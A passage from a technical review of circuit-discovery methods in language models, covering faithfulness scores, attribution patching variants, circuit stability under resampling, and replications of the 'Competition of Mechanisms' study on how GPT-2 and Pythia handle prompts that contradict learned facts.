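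The scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that very high and very low scores may be cancelling out. They also found high variation between prompts for the docstring circuit when they scored it by the probability of the right answer instead of by accuracy. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

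Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that small denominators explain most extreme faithfulness scores, so a score in the tens of thousands of percent need not mean that the circuit's output is far from the full model's. Their score divides the circuit's total effect by the full model's. If the full model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%, although the gap between them is under 2. They define unfaithfulness as the distance of the score from 1. For one subject-verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of only 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but some larger circuits reached about 80.

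An average circuit might fit some prompts badly, so they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. The scores still fluctuated greatly. Prompts with extreme scores tended to be ones where the full model's effect was close to zero, and the raw gap between circuit and model was usually smaller on these prompts. The same trends appeared on the IOI and greater-than tasks and in Pythia-160M.

Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign, which seems right for the outliers but is less clear for the rest. They also found that on prompts where the model's effect is weak, the most important connections shrink more than the others. A circuit of fixed size then captures a smaller share of the total, so it really does account for those prompts less well. They did not test Wang and colleagues' handmade circuit, so small denominators may not explain the spread that Miller and colleagues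 found among ordinary prompts.

Experimenters can exclude prompts with small denominators beforehand. Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the clean run favoured the right count and scored at least 0.5 higher than the counterfactual run. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports only that no denominator was below 0.000001, which would still allow very large ratios. A stricter filter gives more stable scores, but they apply only to prompts where the model shows a clear preference. This considerably limits what the scores cover for the letter-counting models, whose accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing.

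Datta and colleagues also weighted each score by its absolute value when they averaged, so that many scores near zero would not hide a few strong ones. For scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the ordinary mean is 0.30 and the weighted mean is 0.70. The weighted mean helps find components that matter only on some templates, but it overstates how much they matter on a typical prompt.

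## Variation across prompts, samples and approximations

Patching results are usually averages over a set of prompts, and a different set would give a somewhat different average. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that researchers should treat such an average as an estimate, like a poll result. The population being sampled is every pair of clean and counterfactual inputs that an experimenter would count as an instance of the task.

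### Three sources of variation

Let s(i) be a component's exact effect on prompt pair i. Across the population, these effects have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. An experimenter measures the effect on n pairs and takes the average. The typical distance between that average and μ is

standard error = σ / √n

If the experimenter uses a fast approximation instead of exact patching, each measurement also contains an error e(i), so the experimenter averages s(i) + e(i).

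Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error but doesn't reduce σ, because the component's effect itself varies between prompts. Averaging over more prompts reduces approximation error only if the errors on individual prompts cancel. If an approximation usually underestimates the component's effect, adding prompts won't remove that bias.

Suppose a component has a mean effect of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, or 5% of the mean, so there is little doubt that the component matters. But if the circuit includes every component with an average effect above 0.098, about a third of 100-prompt samples will leave this one out. If many components lie close to the cut-off, a circuit can therefore change a good deal between samples even when every average is fairly precise.

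### Attribution patching

Exact patching takes at least one run per component and prompt pair. Méloux and colleagues count two runs per connection and pair for testing every connection. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so testing them all on 1,000 pairs takes about 65 million runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

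Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store every component's activation, a′.
2. Run the model on the clean input and store every activation, a, and the output metric, L.
3. Run a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training. This gives the rate at which L changes with each activation.
4. For each component, multiply the change in its activation by that rate.

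estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. The formula is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the metric's slope at the clean activation stays the same all the way to the counterfactual activation. As written, it estimates the effect of noising, so a helpful component has a negative effect. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, regardless of the number of components.

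Edge attribution patching (EAP) does the same for the connections between components, called edges. Let u be the output of an earlier component on the clean input, u′ its output on the counterfactual input, and r the input of a later component.

estimated edge effect = (u′ − u) · ∂L/∂r

This works because the residual stream is a sum, so replacing u with u′ on a single edge changes r by exactly u′ − u. The same three passes provide all the differences and gradients, so each additional edge requires only one more vector multiplication.

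*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reports that EAP identifies circuits better and much faster than ACDC. The better identification is surprising because ACDC performs the patching that EAP only approximates. The paper recommends running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on the rest.

### Where the linear estimate fails

The linear approximation is poor wherever the slope changes a lot between the two activations. This happens when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its weight on the first is 1/(1 + exp(−q)), where q is the first token's attention score minus the second's. If q is 6 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input, patching lowers the weight from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of −0.498. The slope at q = 6 is 0.0025, so the linear estimate is −6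 × 0.0025 = −0.015, which misses 97% of the change.

Kramár and colleagues found that this caused attribution patching to overlook important attention components. They identified cancellation as a second cause. A component may push the output one way directly and the opposite way through later components. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total effect is 0.1. An approximation that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99, so the estimated total falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

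To handle saturated attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly after swapping in the counterfactual values and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. To handle cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the layer that carries a component's indirect effect reveals the component even if its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

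In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, ordinary attribution patching found the largest effects with less total computation than any other fast method tested, and the two remedies improved it further. The method was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on carefully matched prompts. Averaging over many prompt pairs also made cancellation matter less, because it tended to depend on the particular pair.

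Averaging across prompts can also hide large effects that differ in sign. If a component raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the others, its average effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore average the absolute values of the estimates. But then errors no longer cancel either, so a component with no effect can receive a positive score.

An experimenter can remove an approximation's false positives by patching its highest-ranked components exactly. Components it missed are harder to find, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect that could still be missing.

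### Integrated gradients and conductance

EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) measures the slope at several points instead of one. In the attention example, averaging the slopes at the midpoints of six equal steps from q = 6 to q = 0 and multiplying by −6 gives −0.498, the correct change.

The usual version divides the path between the two inputs into equal steps, rather than the path between two values of an activation. At each step, it mixes the token vectors of the counterfactual and clean inputs in a different proportion and runs the model on the mixture. Let a₀ to a_K be a component's activations along this path, from the counterfactual input to the clean one, and let gₖ be the gradient at step k. Then

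EAP-IG score = (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

Wu and colleagues, whose 2026 paper on variance in circuit discovery traced extreme faithfulness scores to small denominators, object that this formula gives every gradient the same weight. An activation may move a long way during one step and hardly at all during the next, even though the steps in the input are equal. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step:

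CEAP score = Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Their proof that the difference matters uses a function whose output is the sum of two branches. The input changes from 0 to 3, and the table shows the first branch.

| Input | Movement of the activation | Slope of the output | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Total | 5/3 | average 2/3 | 2/3 |

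This branch changes the output by 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. Its EAP-IG score is 5/3 × 2/3, or about 1.11, because the large movement in the middle counts even though it has no effect. The other branch has an effect of 1, and both methods give it a score of 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the branches in the wrong order. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too large, which leaves the order unchanged.)

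Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks branches correctly when their contributions simply add up. The layers of a transformer interact, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a whole model.

The comparison of CEAP and EAP-IG covered subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, it used four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. Each method produced one circuit per set, which gave six pairs of circuits to compare. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's did, or more. Both methods used the same prompts, so where CEAP was more stable, part of EAP-IG's instability must have come from its approximation.

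CEAP's circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour any better. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because both methods score an edge along a path on which the entire input changes, but a faithfulness test ablates all the edges outside the circuit, so the activations follow a different path.

### How much edge effects vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues separated real differences between prompts from approximation error by computing the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from the IOI and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and none of this variation came from approximation.

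They then computed the same effects with EAP, and the standard deviation now often exceeded the mean. EAP's scores generally had both a smaller mean and a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but the mean shrank more, so the ratio of standard deviation to mean rose. EAP thus seems to underestimate the effects of many edges and to make their relative sizes less consistent from prompt to prompt.

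Méloux and colleagues conclude that finding a stable circuit from a finite sample is precarious. However, these ratios of standard deviation to mean describe single prompts, and averaging over prompts reduces them. If the standard deviation of an edge's effect equals its mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to identify edges with large effects, but not to rank edges whose average effects differ by only a few per cent.

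### Circuits from resampled prompts

The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on the sample. The experimenter draws prompts at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some prompts then appear several times and others not at all. Méloux and colleagues created 100 such datasets for each model and task, searched for a circuit in each with EAP-IG, and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the circuits overlapped.

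Two 20-edge circuits that share 10 edges have 30 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index is 10/30, or about 0.33, although each contains half of the other's edges.

They also tried paraphrasing the prompts and drawing new datasets from the same generator. The table shows the average index for each. They did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, which are very simple.

| Model | Task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
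|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | greater-than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| GPT-2 small | subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B | subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
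| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges. This is far more than expected by chance, since two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would almost never share an edge. But researchers who publish a single circuit this stable should expect more than a quarter of its edges to change with another sample.

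The averages in the last row aren't quite comparable, because the last column covers fewer cases. On the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three columns, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement means little, because the circuit there usually consisted of a single edge. Without that score, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50.

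Bootstrapping gives much less stable circuits than drawing new datasets, which is odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate new samples from the same population. For datasets of the same size, the two should give similar results. Méloux and colleagues take the gap to mean that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. The circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers, is another sign that the conditions differ in more than the resampling. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, it averages 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Differences in the size or content of the datasets could explain this. If so, the bootstrap figures would be a less reliable measure of the effect of sampling noise alone.

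Méloux and colleagues also conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The IOI rows support this, but they cover only one GPT-2 model and two closely related Llama models, which also differ from the GPT-2 model in architecture and training.

### Circuits from different settings

Changing the search settings can produce almost entirely different circuits from the same prompts. Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median circuit, a representative of the seven.

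For greater-than, the median circuit had 28 edges and was found by EAP-IG with scores summed over prompts and mean activations as replacement values. Using the median score instead of the sum, and counterfactual activations instead of means, produced a 10-edge circuit. Its Jaccard index with the median circuit was 0.086, which, given their sizes, implies that they shared three edges. For IOI, the median circuit had six edges. A method that averages the gradients at the clean and counterfactual inputs, without any steps in between, found nine edges, one of which was in the median circuit, for a Jaccard index of 0.071.

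Some of this comes from the circuits' different sizes. A 10-edge circuit and a 28-edge circuit can't have an index above 0.36, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. The clearest example is the base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on IOI, where two configurations found circuits of seven and 448 edges. Their index was 0.016, although that value is possible only if all seven edges were among the 448.

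The circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were also too small to explain much. On IOI, their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of prompts. On greater-than, all five configurations that used counterfactual activations had the same circuit error, 0.20, and the same KL divergence to two significant figures, although their circuits ranged from 10 to 23 edges and overlapped little. This suggests that the ablated remainder of the model largely determined the output and the choice of edges hardly mattered. If so, the low Jaccard indices show that the search is unreliable at this scale, but not that the model has several good circuits.

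The results for GPT-2 small are less extreme. Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling, scoring, replacement values and pruning together on the greater-than task, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, but the circuits differed in which of those 464 they included. The most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, but only 94 edges appeared in at least 30%.

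Méloux and colleagues also varied the strength of the corruption in GPT-2 small by adding Gaussian noise to the token vectors at nine amplitudes between 0.01 and 5. The Jaccard index, which measures the overlap between circuits, varied most relative to its mean at an amplitude of about 0.2. This result doesn't show which components gain or lose importance at that amplitude. They interpret the amplitude as part of the question, since weak noise tests which components respond to small deviations in the input and strong noise tests which respond to large ones. They recommend testing a range of amplitudes instead of choosing one.

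### Whether each template has its own circuit

Wu and colleagues argue that some of the variation arises because researchers pool prompts that the model processes in different ways. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and compared the circuits across templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks.

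Pooling such templates adds sampling noise. Suppose an edge has an effect of 1 on every prompt from one template and 0 on every prompt from another. In a random sample of 100 prompts, with both templates equally likely, the edge's average effect is the share of prompts from the first template, which has a standard error of 0.05. All of this error comes from the mix of templates, because the effect doesn't vary within either one. The experimenter can eliminate it by including the same number of prompts from each template, but the average would then be 0.5, which isn't the edge's effect on prompts from either template.

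This appears to conflict with the high overlap between paraphrases in Méloux and colleagues' table. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier version of that paper as evidence that paraphrasing can change circuits dramatically, but the published version reports an average overlap of 0.799. However, Méloux and colleagues compared circuits found by averaging over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging can hide differences between templates if each dataset contains a similar mix of them.

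Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms, as with Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits for rare and common tokens. An experimenter can test this by running one prompt with another prompt's circuit. Wu and colleagues describe one such case, with circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", which had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form. With the prompt's own circuit, the margin fell to 0.072. With the first prompt's circuit, the wrong form was more probable by 0.224.

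They conclude that the transferred circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction, but a simpler explanation is that it had no effect. In this test, every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the counterfactual prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form. A circuit with no effect would leave the model's answer to that prompt unchanged, so the margin would probably be negative. The result therefore shows that the circuit failed to transfer, but not necessarily that it had the reverse effect. The test also used only one pair of prompts.

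Wu and colleagues argue from the differences between templates that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers all the countless ways people can phrase a task. They considered whether models trained to have mostly zero weights, which other researchers had found to contain smaller circuits, might use one circuit for every template. On a coding task, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in such a model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with a similar test loss, so sparsity did not increase the overlap. Each of these circuits contained about 5.2% of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by only about 0.03, so the templates evidently share part of their circuits.

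They also suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Each task would then have one circuit by definition. Experimenters would still have to find out which prompts share a circuit, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to do this yet.

### A case reported as stable across training runs

All these comparisons keep the model fixed, but a model retrained with a different random seed may solve the task with different components. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, report stable results across seeds for modular arithmetic, which here means calculating with remainders after division by 97. They trained a 48-layer transformer on this task alone and patched its attention heads between problems with different numbers. Across five training runs, the mediation scores of the five most important heads had a standard deviation below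 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues describe the stable components as "these specific heads (or their architectural equivalents)". The qualification matters because training doesn't tie a role to a particular head number, so different heads may perform the same role in different runs. The top five scores could then be stable even if the heads themselves differed. The finding is better evidence that training repeatedly produces a few heads of similar importance than that it produces the same circuit.

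The task's inputs also vary less than natural language does. There are 9,409 possible addition problems, all of the same form, so an experimenter could patch every one and have no sampling error. Stable results under these conditions are compatible with the instability found in models trained on ordinary text.

### Instability and non-identifiability

An explanation is non-identifiable if other explanations fit the evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from instability, where the result changes when the experimenter repeats the search under slightly different conditions. More data can fix instability caused by a small sample, but non-identifiability would remain even with infinitely many prompts.

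A search can return the same circuit every time even if that circuit is not the only adequate one. Suppose two heads do the same job, either is enough, and their measured effects are 0.50 and 0.49. Given enough prompts, a search that keeps only the stronger head will always find the same circuit, although a circuit with the other head would work about as well. Results can also vary when the model has only one adequate circuit, since a search with 20 prompts and a crude approximation might return a different wrong circuit each time.

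Méloux and colleagues measured only instability. In GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices sometimes clustered around several values instead of one. This would happen if the search switched between a few distinct circuits, but the researchers note that a small number of edges near the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

Further experiments could separate the causes. If the overlap keeps rising as the experimenter adds prompts, the sample was too small. If exact patching gives more stable circuits than EAP on the same prompts, the approximation is partly responsible. If neither change helps, and the competing circuits all reproduce the model's behaviour on new prompts, non-identifiability becomes the most likely explanation. The tiny Llama circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour on IOI, so they don't meet this last condition.

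### A reporting threshold of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variability of the circuit error under bootstrap resampling. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two 20-edge circuits must share at least 18 edges to exceed 0.8. In their own bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit in GPT-2 small meets this threshold.

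Reporting the index is worthwhile because a single published circuit doesn't show how much it depends on the sample, but the threshold has weaknesses. It treats an edge with a huge effect the same as one that barely passed the cut-off, so a circuit with a stable core of important edges can fail because its weaker edges change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that weighting the index by importance might reveal such a core. Circuit size also affects the result, since a one-edge circuit passes easily if one edge dominates, and a circuit containing nearly every edge passes automatically.

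The number of prompts also affects whether a circuit passes. Using more prompts in each resample usually raises the average index, because the edge scores become more precise. Raising the number of resamples from 100 to 1,000 makes the average more precise but doesn't tend to raise it. Two studies of the same model could therefore get indices on opposite sides of 0.8 only because one had a larger dataset, so the index is hard to interpret without knowing the number of prompts and the size of the circuit.

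A high index is not evidence that the circuit is right, either. Wu and colleagues note that a method could score perfectly by choosing the same circuit for every task, so they also checked CEAP's faithfulness. An approximation that always misses the same saturated attention heads would also look stable. And because every bootstrap sample comes from the original dataset, the index doesn't measure whether the circuit would stay the same with a new template or a different counterfactual.

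Researchers who run the bootstrap can also report how often each edge appears, without further computation. For a 20-edge circuit with an average index of 0.6, this would show whether 15 edges appear in every resample and the rest only in some, or whether all 20 are uncertain.

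## What reproducibility studies have found

Resampling the prompts can't reveal a bug in the code or a mistake in the dataset, because every resample passes through both. Another team has to redo the work to find such problems. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024), a review of 101 papers, sorts research of this kind into eight categories. Three kinds of test are the most relevant to patching studies:

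- Repeating a study with its own method, models and data. If the result doesn't come back, the original probably depended on an error or on a setting that the paper left out.
- Changing the method but keeping the question. A different result shows that the finding depends on how the experimenter measured it.
- Moving the method to new models or data. A different result limits the scope of the finding but doesn't make the original wrong.

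Four studies from 2025 include a repeat of earlier work. Three of them concern the same paper, and all four have authors at the University of Amsterdam.

### A fact against a false statement

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) studied what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from training or copy "Google" from the prompt. The paper calls "Google" the counterfactual token, although there is only one prompt and therefore no counterfactual input.

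One study tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 prompts each, built from a dataset by Meng and colleagues. GPT-2 small favored the true answer over the competing one in only 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B in only 30%.

Most of their experiments only read out activations. They took a component's output at the last position, converted it to logits with the matrix that the model uses for its final prediction, and computed

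Δ = logit added to the false answer − logit added to the true answer

A positive Δ means the component favours copying. Δ measures only a component's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. By this measure, attention layers mattered more than MLPs, and the first five layers hardly mattered. In GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favoured the false answer. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 favoured the true answer and accounted for about 70% of the model's total negative Δ. These two heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit, and they don't seem to retrieve "Apple".

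All six heads also belong to Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit. The four that favour the false answer are the three Name Movers and a Backup Name Mover, and the other two are the Negative Name Movers. Two research teams therefore found the same heads copying and suppressing words in quite different tasks.

Ortu and colleagues also intervened in two ways. Ablating 10.7 and 11.10 together reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. They then did the opposite and boosted the two heads, multiplying the attention that each pays from the last token to the false answer:

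attention to the false answer ← α × attention to the false answer

With α = 5, the true answer won in about 50% of cases. Boosting three attention heads in Pythia (17.28, 20.18 and 21.8) also raised the true answer's win rate to about 50%.

The boost multiplies a head's attention weights after they have been normalized to sum to 1, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 2.5, which no prompt could produce. This differs from activation patching, which takes the new value from another input. The boost measures how strongly these heads can steer the model, while the ablation is closer to measuring what they contribute in an ordinary run.

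### Three replications

The three replications were all published in 2025 in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal. They are *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* by Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues; *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by Campregher, Chen and colleagues; and *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues. None shares an author with the original study, but the index ML Anthology lists Maria Heuss as a co-author of all three, so they aren't fully independent of one another.

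| Study | Kinds of test | What it only reads out | Where it intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiegman and colleagues | repeat on GPT-2, changed method | scores of the two answers through the layers, with an added metric | boosts several heads together and suppresses copying heads |
| Campregher and colleagues | repeat on both models, new data | heads' contributions by opening word and by subject area | boosts the original heads on reworded prompts and on true statements, and boosts random heads as a control |
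| Dotsinski and colleagues | repeat on both models, new model and data | contributions of layers, positions and heads | boosts the original heads on new prompts and subject areas, and other heads in Llama 3.1 8B |

Dotsinski and colleagues usually call the boost an "ablation", although multiplying a weight by 5 strengthens the head.

### What held

Campregher and colleagues re-ran the central intervention on GPT-2 small and got almost the same numbers as the original study. Without a boost, the model gave the true answer on 4.12% of 10,000 prompts, compared with 4.13% originally. Setting α to 0 reduced this to 0.65%, which matches the original figure, and setting it to 5 raised it to 50.32%, compared with about 50% originally. Such close agreement is to be expected, since they adapted the original code and used the original data. It confirms that the published results follow from the published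 materials.

A reproducibility study found one small mismatch with the results of Ortu and colleagues, who had reported α = 5 as the best setting. In the reproduction, α = 10 gave 5,274 true answers, slightly more than α = 5. At α = 100, the model gave only 70 true answers and mostly produced unrelated words.

The control experiment is more informative than the repeat of the original one. It boosted random other heads in the same layers by up to 10 times, and GPT-2 small still mostly gave the false answer. The rise in true answers therefore depends on which heads are boosted, and isn't a general effect of distorting attention.

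Dotsinski and colleagues ran the test on a corrected dataset of 6,098 prompts. The true answer's share rose from 4.98% to 46.15%, again close to the original result.

The readouts also gave consistent results, at least for where the competition occurs. In GPT-2 small, Dotsinski and colleagues found peak values of Δ of about 1.3 for attention layers and 0.7 for MLPs. Wiegman and colleagues added a metric that uses softmax to convert the logits at each layer into probabilities, and also found that the competition arises mainly in later layers. However, this metric itself favours later layers, which weakens the support it provides. If all of GPT-2's other tokens had logits of 0, an answer with a logit of 5 would have a probability of only 0.3%. The metric could therefore miss a clear preference between two answers in an early layer.

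Wiegman and colleagues also report that boosting several heads at once has a synergistic effect on accuracy, which grows further when copying heads are suppressed. Measuring accuracy can create apparent synergy even when the heads' contributions simply add up. For example, if the false answer leads by 1.5 and each of two heads can reduce that lead by 1, neither head changes the answer alone, but together they do.

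### What the heads suppress

The replications disagree with Ortu and colleagues, and partly with each other, about what the two suppressing heads do. Campregher and colleagues compare three earlier accounts. Ortu and colleagues describe heads that suppress the false answer. McDougall and colleagues concluded in 2023 that head 10.7 suppresses copying in general. Also in 2023, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick boosted heads in Pythia-1.4B on prompts about capital cities, but the share of true answers never exceeded 20%.

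Campregher and colleagues tested whether the attention heads suppress only falsehoods or any copied word by putting a true statement in the prompt, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Boosting the heads should make little difference if they suppress only falsehoods, but should reduce the number of true answers if they suppress any copied word.

The boost reduced the share of true answers. GPT-2 small gave the true answer on less than 90% of prompts with α = 5 and less than 70% with α = 10. Pythia also fell below 70% with α = 10, and mostly answered "the" or "also" instead. The IOI task suggests a similar effect, since the Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right name in prompts that contain no false statement. Some of the drop could still be general damage from the boost, because the random-head control used prompts with false statements.

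Wiegman and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They describe the heads as "copy regulators" that penalise copying the false answer and reward copying true information. The claim about true information is hard to reconcile with Campregher and colleagues' result with true statements. The heads may only appear to reward true copies, because many subjects contain the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Once the boosted heads suppress the false answer, a true answer that other heads copy from the subject can become the model's prediction.

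The 20% ceiling in Pythia-1.4B remains unexplained because Campregher and colleagues didn't re-run that model. They suspect that Yu and colleagues boosted each head's attention to every position, not just to the false answer, but they can't confirm this from the earlier paper.

### When the subject contains the answer

In 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contains the true answer, so the model can copy it instead of recalling a fact. Campregher and colleagues separated these prompts from the rest. With α = 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer on about 53% of all prompts, but the rate was 71% when the subject contained the answer and 23% when it didn't. In the second group, the model gave neither answer 45% of the time.

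Only 28.6% of the Pythia prompts contain the answer, and the gap between prompts with and without it was much smaller. On prompts without the answer, the boost raised Pythia's share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. This is smaller than the original rise to 50%, but it doesn't depend on a hint in the subject.

Dotsinski and colleagues found the same problem by sorting the GPT-2 prompts by subject area. Cars and computers made up over half of the dataset. Nearly all of these prompts asked which company makes a product, and the product's name usually started with the company's name. After the boost, the true answer won more often than the false one for cars, computers, and internet and telecoms, but the false answer still won in every other area.

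The study also tested the boost on MQuAKE, a dataset with more prompts about entertainment, sport and law. The boost generally had less effect there, but only 228 prompts passed the filters. On prompts about computers, the boost raised the number of true answers from 2 of 9 to 8 of 9, but nine prompts are too few to show much.

Ortu and colleagues found that early layers hold the true answer mainly at the subject's tokens. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced this pattern in GPT-2 small, but not for prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely contains the answer. They didn't find it in Pythia-6.9B either, and they point out that the original paper's own Pythia results don't show it.

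Averaging over subject areas can also hide heads. Campregher and colleagues found that heads 18.10 and 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B favour the false answer in some areas and the true one in others. Over the whole dataset, head 24.5 has a mean Δ of 0.03 but a standard deviation of 0.78, so a ranking by mean would miss it. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength but not in direction. The researchers take this difference between the models as a sign that heads specialise more in larger models, but say that confirming it would require testing several sizes of the same architecture. These results are readouts, and the researchers didn't intervene on the heads to test whether their effects also change direction.

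### How the wording changes the result

The original prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, and this repetition itself encourages copying. Campregher and colleagues rewrote one or both sentences. In the "Consider" form, for example, the iPhone sentence would become "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the true answer.

| First sentence | Second sentence | No boost | α = 5 | α = 10 |
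|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | plain | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 0.5% | 29.0% | 44.8% |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 0.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% |
| plain | "Consider" | 6.0% | 61.8% | 39.2% |
| "Consider" | plain | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |

Campregher and colleagues found that the boost helped in all nine combinations they tried, by 33 to 56 percentage points at its best setting, so the direction of the effect is robust. The best setting depends on the wording, with α = 10 working better when both sentences have the same form and α = 5 when the forms differ. They suggest that matching sentences encourage copying more strongly, so the heads need a larger boost to overcome it.

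Dotsinski and colleagues changed the second sentence into a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". Without any intervention, GPT-2 small then gave the true answer on 49.8% of prompts, compared with 4.98% for the original form. Rewording the prompt did about as much as boosting the heads. The comparison is inexact because the two sets of prompts contain partly different facts.

With both the question and the boost, they report that the true answer's share was 94.02%, counting only the prompts on which the model gave either the true or the false answer. Across all 4,329 prompts, the model gave the true answer on 2,751 (63.5%), the false answer on 175 and something else on 1,403. The boost nearly eliminated the false answer, but on more than half of the prompts where the false answer disappeared, the model gave another word instead of the true answer.

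They also replaced "Redefine" with other opening words and concluded that the boost's effectiveness depends largely on this choice.

| Opening word | True answers without boost | True answers with boost | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 1.90% | 30.83% | 23 |
| Fact Check | 3.39% | 32.12% | 13 |
| Verify | 4.26% | 42.74% | 17 |
| Redefine | 4.98% | 46.15% | 16 |
| Validate | 6.28% | 50.16% | 15 |
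| Assess | 6.38% | 49.13% | 14 |

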